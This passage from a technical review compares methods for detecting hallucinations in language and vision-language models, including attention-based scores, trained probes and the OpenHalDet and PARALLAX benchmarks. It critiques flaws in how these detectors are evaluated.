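| Chinese biographies | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
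| German biographies | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

All the trained methods kept much of their advantage on new subjects, unlike those in Vazhentsev and colleagues' test. But the new subjects were fairly close to the training data, since every prompt asked for a description of something famous and GPT-4o labelled all the claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues changed the task itself, for example from translation to mathematics.

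The uncertainty head's lead over the other methods could come from its larger network, so Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same network on different inputs. On held-out biographies, the network scored 0.64 with attention and token probabilities, 0.61 with lookback ratios and 0.58 with hidden states. Adding hidden states to attention and token probabilities lowered the score to 0.59. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject, and networks that used them began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention could often train for more than ten.

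The attention weight on the previous token was most strongly linked with errors, as in RAUQ, but only in a minority of attention heads. The uncertainty head added about 5 per cent to the run time.

### Errors against a source and errors of recall

If the lookback ratio measures reliance on a source, attention should detect statements the source does not support better than it detects facts the model recalls incorrectly. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested this in *The Map of Misbelief* with an earlier version of RAUQ. They call statements the source does not support intrinsic errors, even if the statements are true, and incorrectly recalled facts extrinsic errors.

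For recall errors, they used questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. For errors against a source, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict known facts or contradict themselves. They also changed RAUQ by replacing the attention weight on the previous token with the average weight on all prompt tokens. Across six chat models, semantic entropy detected recall errors best, while the versions of RAUQ that average attention over the prompt, or over all earlier tokens, detected errors against a source best.

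The results for Qwen2.5 7B on passages that contradict themselves look impressive:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 |
| RAUQ | 0.71 |
| RAUQ with attention to the prompt | 0.72 |

But attention can hardly be the reason for the result in the last row. The weights in a head sum to one, so the average weight on a 200-token prompt can't exceed 0.005. Nearly all of a token's confidence after the first is then α times its probability, and for an answer of N tokens the score is close to

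mean negative log-probability + ((N − 1)/N) × log(1/α)

The first term ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, and the second depends only on length. With α = 0.2, the second term is 0 for a one-token answer, 1.29 for five tokens and almost 1.61 for a long answer. The improvement over perplexity may therefore come mostly from treating longer answers as riskier. Hajji and colleagues note that the attention values are generally low, which is why averaging over the prompt gave almost the same results as averaging over all earlier tokens.

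This would also explain a finding that seems to conflict with Vazhentsev and colleagues' work. Across all the data sets combined, averaging the heads gave a slightly higher AUROC than choosing one head per layer for five of the six models. If attention has little influence on the score, the choice of heads hardly matters. The researchers also chose α to maximize AUROC on some of the same data they used for the test, an advantage the other methods did not have.

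Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests of two instruction-tuned models provide somewhat better support. Attention Score, which does not use token probabilities, was the best method on summaries, scoring 0.32 and 0.23 compared with 0.20 and 0.15 for RAUQ. On questions, it scored only 0.11 and 0.09. The summary ratings measured agreement with the original document, so the errors in the summaries were errors against a source. However, Attention Score did poorly on translation, which also has a source. It also includes attention within the prompt, so it may partly reflect document length.

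Attention can also help detect errors of recall. The biographies in Shelmanov and colleagues' study had no source text, yet attention and token probabilities together detected false claims better than hidden states did. SAT Probe, an earlier method that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe, links factual errors to low attention on the words in a question that restrict the answer, such as the director's name and the year in a question about a film. However, a model can attend to the right part of a source and still misread it. For example, it may attend heavily to both names in a contract but confuse the buyer with the seller in its summary.

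## Comparisons of all the signals under the same conditions

Papers often report very different AUROCs for the same detector because they use different models, questions and labels. Two studies from 2026 tested many detectors under the same conditions. In both, the best results came mostly from probes trained on labelled answers. But the two studies' results for these probes were very different when a model answered from supplied documents.

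### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues, compared hallucination detectors on answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts came from 17 data sets covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and OpenHalDet excluded the abstentions. Every detector scored the same answers, and the sampling methods used the same five extra samples. The probes were trained on 60 per cent of the answers, and the test used 20 per cent.

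The table shows average AUROCs over all 17 data sets. The last two columns compare the best probe trained on correctness labels with the best method that needs no training.

| Model | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal states | Best probe | Best untrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.755 (MIND) | 0.693 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.784 (SAPLMA) | 0.732 (perplexity) |
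| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.757 (SAPLMA) | 0.718 (P(True)) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.757 (MIND) | 0.706 (P(True)) |

SelfCheckGPT measures how well the sampled answers agree with the original one. MIND is a small neural network that takes the last layer's hidden states as input, both at the final token and averaged over the answer.

Methods that use internal states scored little better on average than those that use token probabilities, and on Llama 3.2 3B they had the lowest average of the three families by a narrow margin. But the internal-state family includes both very good and very poor methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, their scores ranged from 0.574 (contrast-consistent search) to 0.784. The best probe beat the best untrained method by 0.04 to 0.06 on every model.

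MIND and SEP were designed to work without correctness labels, but Li and colleagues used such labels to train both, so the results apply to supervised probes rather than to the original methods. They also changed semantic entropy, using five samples instead of ten and a different model to group them. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.58 to 0.62. With Llama 3.2 3B, it reached 0.79 on trivia but only 0.50 on school maths, probably because two long worked solutions rarely imply each other, which leaves every sample in its own group.

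Probes also need enough labelled answers. In a smaller run with at most 100 examples per data set, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 on four data sets, compared with 0.72 on the same four in the main test. PARALLAX (Hussain and Kantarcioglu), the other large comparison, found that on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA came close to its best result with 250 labelled answers.

The ranking changes with the task. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

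| Task | Best label-trained probe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 (MIND) | 0.71 (perplexity) |
| Answers from documents | 0.70 (SAPLMA) | 0.62 (perplexity) |
| Summaries | 0.62 (PRISM) | 0.70 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (MIND) | 0.77 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Science theorems | 0.81 (MIND) | 0.74 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Code | 0.73 (SAPLMA) | 0.77 (P(True)) |
| Tool use | 0.88 (MIND) | 0.70 (SAR) |
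| Reading in many languages | 0.75 (MIND) | 0.80 (SAR) |

PRISM is a probe on hidden states influenced by a prompt about truthfulness. The best probe led on all four models for question answering, answers from documents, science theorems and tool use, and on three of the four for summaries. No signal led consistently on mathematics, code or multilingual reading.

The code results are especially uncertain because one of the two code data sets had only 33 test answers. On that set, P(True) scored 0.87 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.97) and SAPLMA scored 0.78 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.94).

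Seven of the data sets also have results for Llama-3.3-70B. On these, the best probe, MIND, scored an average of 0.80, P(True) 0.74, perplexity 0.72 and the model's stated confidence 0.71. Stated confidence averaged 0.61 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same data sets. It thus seems more useful in larger Llama models, although the models also differ in version.

### Why no score falls below 0.5

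None of the more than 1,000 individual AUROC results for the four main models is below 0.5, although chance alone should put about half of the useless detectors below it. This is because Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the direction of each score. If a detector ranks the answers backwards, they reverse it, so an AUROC of 0.42 becomes 0.58.

Someone using the detector could not do this without labels for the new answers. The rule also inflates the results of useless detectors, especially on small test sets. Random scores would average about 0.51 on the 1,964 trivia answers but about 0.59 on the 33 code answers. Strong probes gain almost nothing from the rule, so it makes the gap between good and bad detectors look smaller than it is.

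Hussain and Kantarcioglu report reversed scores without flipping them. Their measure of how much hidden states vary between samples had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because the model repeats popular myths with little variation. The other study's rule would have turned this into 0.73, hiding the fact that the score tends to rate wrong answers as safer than correct ones.

The OpenHalDet results for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA need further caution. Every AUROC there is consistent with a test set that has only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers, as eight right and eight wrong answers would give. SAPLMA scored 0.95 on this data set and MIND scored 0.58. Without HotpotQA, MIND would be ahead of SAPLMA on that model, by 0.752 to 0.745.

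Length-normalized entropy, which averages the log-probabilities of the sampled answers, has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 data sets for Qwen3 8B. The program uses the original answer's log-probabilities when those of the samples are missing, so it probably computed perplexity twice. HaloScope, another hidden-state method, has identical scores for the two smaller Llama models on nine data sets, which looks like a copying error.

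### Test data that give the answer away

PARALLAX covers 22 methods, 12 models and six data sets, though only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with every method. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress comes from flawed test data. In four of the six data sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, neither written by the model.

Suppose the correct answer in such a prompt is "Vermeer" and the false one is "The painter was Rembrandt, who finished it in 1642". If the false answer is longer in most pairs, a probe can learn to detect length. Its AUROC will then be high even if the hidden states contain no sign of truth or uncertainty.

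The text-similarity baseline TxtEmb measures how much the wording reveals. It represents each text by its words, with more weight on rare ones, and computes the cosine between the two vectors. Without using the language model, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote. It reached 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The baseline is a somewhat unfair control. Its printed formula compares the false answer with the correct one, which gives a single number per pair and can't rank one answer above the other. The program must therefore do something else, perhaps comparing each answer with the reference, which would give the baseline access to the correct answer. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers would better test what a probe could pick up.

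DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 once the model wrote its own answers, which is better evidence of the flaw. But such probes may be able to score higher than this, since Li and colleagues obtained 0.80 for SAPLMA with the same model's own answers to HaluEval questions.

Not every method benefited from the flaw. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the original HaluEval, perhaps because it uses a single token, whereas DRIFT averages over the whole answer and so keeps more information about its wording.

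When the prompt does not contain answers, the best results are on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. Most methods that do not learn from correctness labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68. HaluBench may also contain clues. The text baseline scored 0.77 on it in the main results, but about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. A DRIFT probe trained on the flawed HaluEval data also transferred better to HaluBench (0.73) than to any other data set.

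SAPLMA and DRIFT beat the text baseline only slightly on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.75 and 0.73 against 0.69. The researchers treat a lead of less than 0.05 over the baseline as a likely effect of the wording, and this applies to DRIFT's lead of 0.04.

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, which allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Li and colleagues, model's own answers | Hussain and Kantarcioglu, supplied answers |
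|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PRISM | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HaloScope | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Token log-probability | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SEP | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The studies agree to within 0.08 on the first five methods. They differ much more on SEP and MIND, which only OpenHalDet trained on correctness labels. This suggests that the labels, rather than the design of these two probes, explain most of their success. Token log-probability also stopped being useful on supplied answers, as expected, because it measures how likely the model would have been to write the text itself.

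### The disagreement on RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests whether a model's answers stay faithful to supplied documents. OpenHalDet reports an AUROC of 0.78 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.70 to 0.76 with the other three models. PARALLAX reports 0.46 for SAPLMA on the same dataset.

PARALLAX states in its text that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and calls it an unsolved benchmark. But its main table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for the variation of hidden states between samples. The row for the best result on each data set gives 0.57 for RAGTruth, which is inconsistent with the 0.78. Either the 0.78 is an error in the table, or one method worked fairly well on this benchmark.

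The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the answers | The model under test | Almost certainly other models |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | People |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Numerical precision | Not specified | 4 bits per parameter |
| SAPLMA classifier | Small neural network | Logistic regression |
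| Sample | 60% for training, 20% for testing | 500 answers, 80% for training |

The labels, models and classifiers are known to differ. There is also strong but indirect evidence that Llama-3.3-70B did not write the answers used in PARALLAX, although the paper's description of them as freely generated and labelled by experts suggests that it did. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models whose answers the corpus contains: three Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answers from another model would have needed new labels. *ReDeEP* (2024) had to employ three annotators to label Llama 3 8B's answers, and PARALLAX mentions no such work.

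The share of errors supports the same conclusion. In PARALLAX, 153 of the 500 answers (30.6 per cent) contain a hallucination. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 29.6 per cent for the stored answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

Sampling error can't explain the gap. If the test used 100 answers, the 95% margin around 0.46 is about ±0.12. The published intervals for other data sets are narrow enough that the researchers may have scored all 500 answers through cross-validation, which would reduce the margin to about ±0.06.

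Compression is also an unlikely cause, since the same compressed model gave 0.91 on HaluBench. Differences between the classifiers can't fully explain the gap, because untrained methods show a similar one. On RAGTruth, perplexity scored 0.71 in OpenHalDet with Llama 3.1 8B, while mean log-probability, which ranks answers the same way, scored 0.52 in PARALLAX. The main cause must affect both trained and untrained methods, so the remaining candidates are the answers, the labels and the model.

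Authorship is the most plausible of these explanations, since token probabilities are less informative about text that the model did not write. But it doesn't fully explain why the probes did no better than chance. The error rates in the question-answering part range from 4.4 per cent for GPT-4 to 51.2 per cent for Llama-2-7B, and ranking the answers only by the error rate of the model that wrote them would give an AUROC of 0.72. A probe trained on answers from a mixture of these models should have picked up some of their style and done better than chance. Either the 500 answers came mostly from one model, or something else went wrong, such as a mismatch between labels and hidden states.

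The labels may also matter. According to *RAGTruth* (2024), two people marked every unsupported passage in each answer, and they agreed on whether there were any in 91.8 per cent of the answers. One small unsupported detail in a long answer may barely affect the hidden states. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini judged each answer as a whole and may have missed such details. If its mistakes depend on the wording, a probe can learn to predict them, which would make OpenHalDet's result too high. In PARALLAX, SAPLMA also failed on the legal questions, the other data set with expert labels, but two data sets are too few to establish a pattern.

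OpenHalDet's split could have inflated the result too. RAGTruth contains each prompt six times, once for each model that answered it. The split preserved the share of wrong answers, but OpenHalDet doesn't describe any step that kept copies of a prompt together. If it used all the copies, a probe could have been trained on prompts that were also in the test set. This would help SAPLMA but not perplexity, which requires no training.

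With the labels collected for *ReDeEP*, SAPLMA and perplexity could be tested on Llama 3 8B's own answers, once against the human labels and once against GPT-4o-mini's. This would directly separate the effect of the labels from the effect of which model wrote the answers.

### Combining groups of features

If logits, hidden states and attention contain different information, a detector that uses all of them should do better than one that uses any of them alone. *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. For each question to Llama-2-7B, it recorded the attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state in every layer at the last input token. It stacked these vectors like the colour channels of an image and trained an image-recognition network to predict whether the answer was correct. An additional training objective, a contrastive loss, pulled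 the network's summaries of correct cases together and pushed them away from those of wrong ones.

The table shows how often the prediction was right at a fixed cutoff of 0.5:

| Input | TriviaQA | BoolQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Hidden state | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All three, without the contrastive loss | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

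Feed-forward outputs worked best for recalling facts, and attention outputs worked best for reading a passage (SQuAD), which fits the idea that attention brings in information from the text. Combining the three inputs beat the best single one on all six data sets, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The training method mattered just as much. On TriviaQA, the full combination trained without the contrastive loss did no better than hidden states alone trained with it. Accuracy fell to between 0.54 and 0.62 when Beigi and colleagues tested the network on a type of task it had not been trained on.

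Combining probes was less successful in PARALLAX, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed the scores of four of their own probes, including DRIFT, into a logistic regression. Compared with the best single method, AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA and from 0.57 to 0.51 on RAGTruth. It rose from 0.915 to 0.956 on HaluBench, but one of the four probes had scored 0.966 there alone.

They conclude that the problem is the quality of the signals, not the way of combining them. The test is too narrow to show this in general, because all four probes used the same hidden states and several were close to chance on the harder data sets. Adding such scores gives the regression more noise to fit and little new information. The cybersecurity tests described earlier combined more varied signals, and there a probe added 0.002 to 0.060 to the AUROC of a detector that already used the text and token probabilities.

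### Seven detectors for image captions

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and sometimes describes objects that are not in the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of detecting these errors from the model's internal values. Six models described 5,000 photographs, and a program compared the objects in each caption with those that people had marked in the image.

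The researchers added a baseline that uses only how far into the caption an object first appears, ignoring the image and the caption's content. Objects that appear later are more often false. This baseline had an average AUROC of 0.80, whether or not they divided the position by the caption's length, compared with 0.81 for the best two detectors, SVAR and PAS. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length (0.85) beat all seven detectors. The internal signals had a clearer advantage on newer models, such as Gemma 4, where the best detector scored 0.80 and position at most 0.73.

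SVAR adds up a word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the caption so far. Both depend on position, probably because attention weights sum to one. As the caption grows, the image shares that total with more caption tokens, even when the next object is really in the image.

To test this dependence, the researchers deleted all the sentences before an object and measured how far its risk score fell. They then restored the object to its original position by filling the gap with text unrelated to the image. The part of the fall that this reversed was attributed to position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, that share was 93 per cent for SVAR and 98 per cent for PAS. It was 67 per cent for GLSim and 20 per cent for Contextual Lens, which both compare the hidden states of words and image regions.

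In another test, the researchers kept the caption but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. A detector that relies on the image should then fail. The performance of token probability, entropy and Internal Confidence (how well the image regions alone predict the object) fell to chance or below. The performance of SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so they had barely relied on the image.

This makes SVAR and PAS fragile. When the prompt asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, false objects appeared earlier in the captions, and the performance of both methods fell nearly to chance. The methods based on hidden states were less affected.

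Combining the signals helped considerably in this study. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on captions for another 5,000 images, adding one group of scores at a time. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are areas under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.23:

| Signals | Score |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Adding attention (SVAR and PAS) | 0.53 |
| Adding similarity between words and image (GLSim and Contextual Lens) | 0.61 |
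| Adding Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| Adding token probability and entropy | 0.71 |

Attention added little because it mostly repeated the information in position. Token probability and entropy were among the weakest detectors alone, but they raised the combined score by 0.05 because they caught different errors from the other signals. The full combination was also the best on the other models, although each group's contribution varied.
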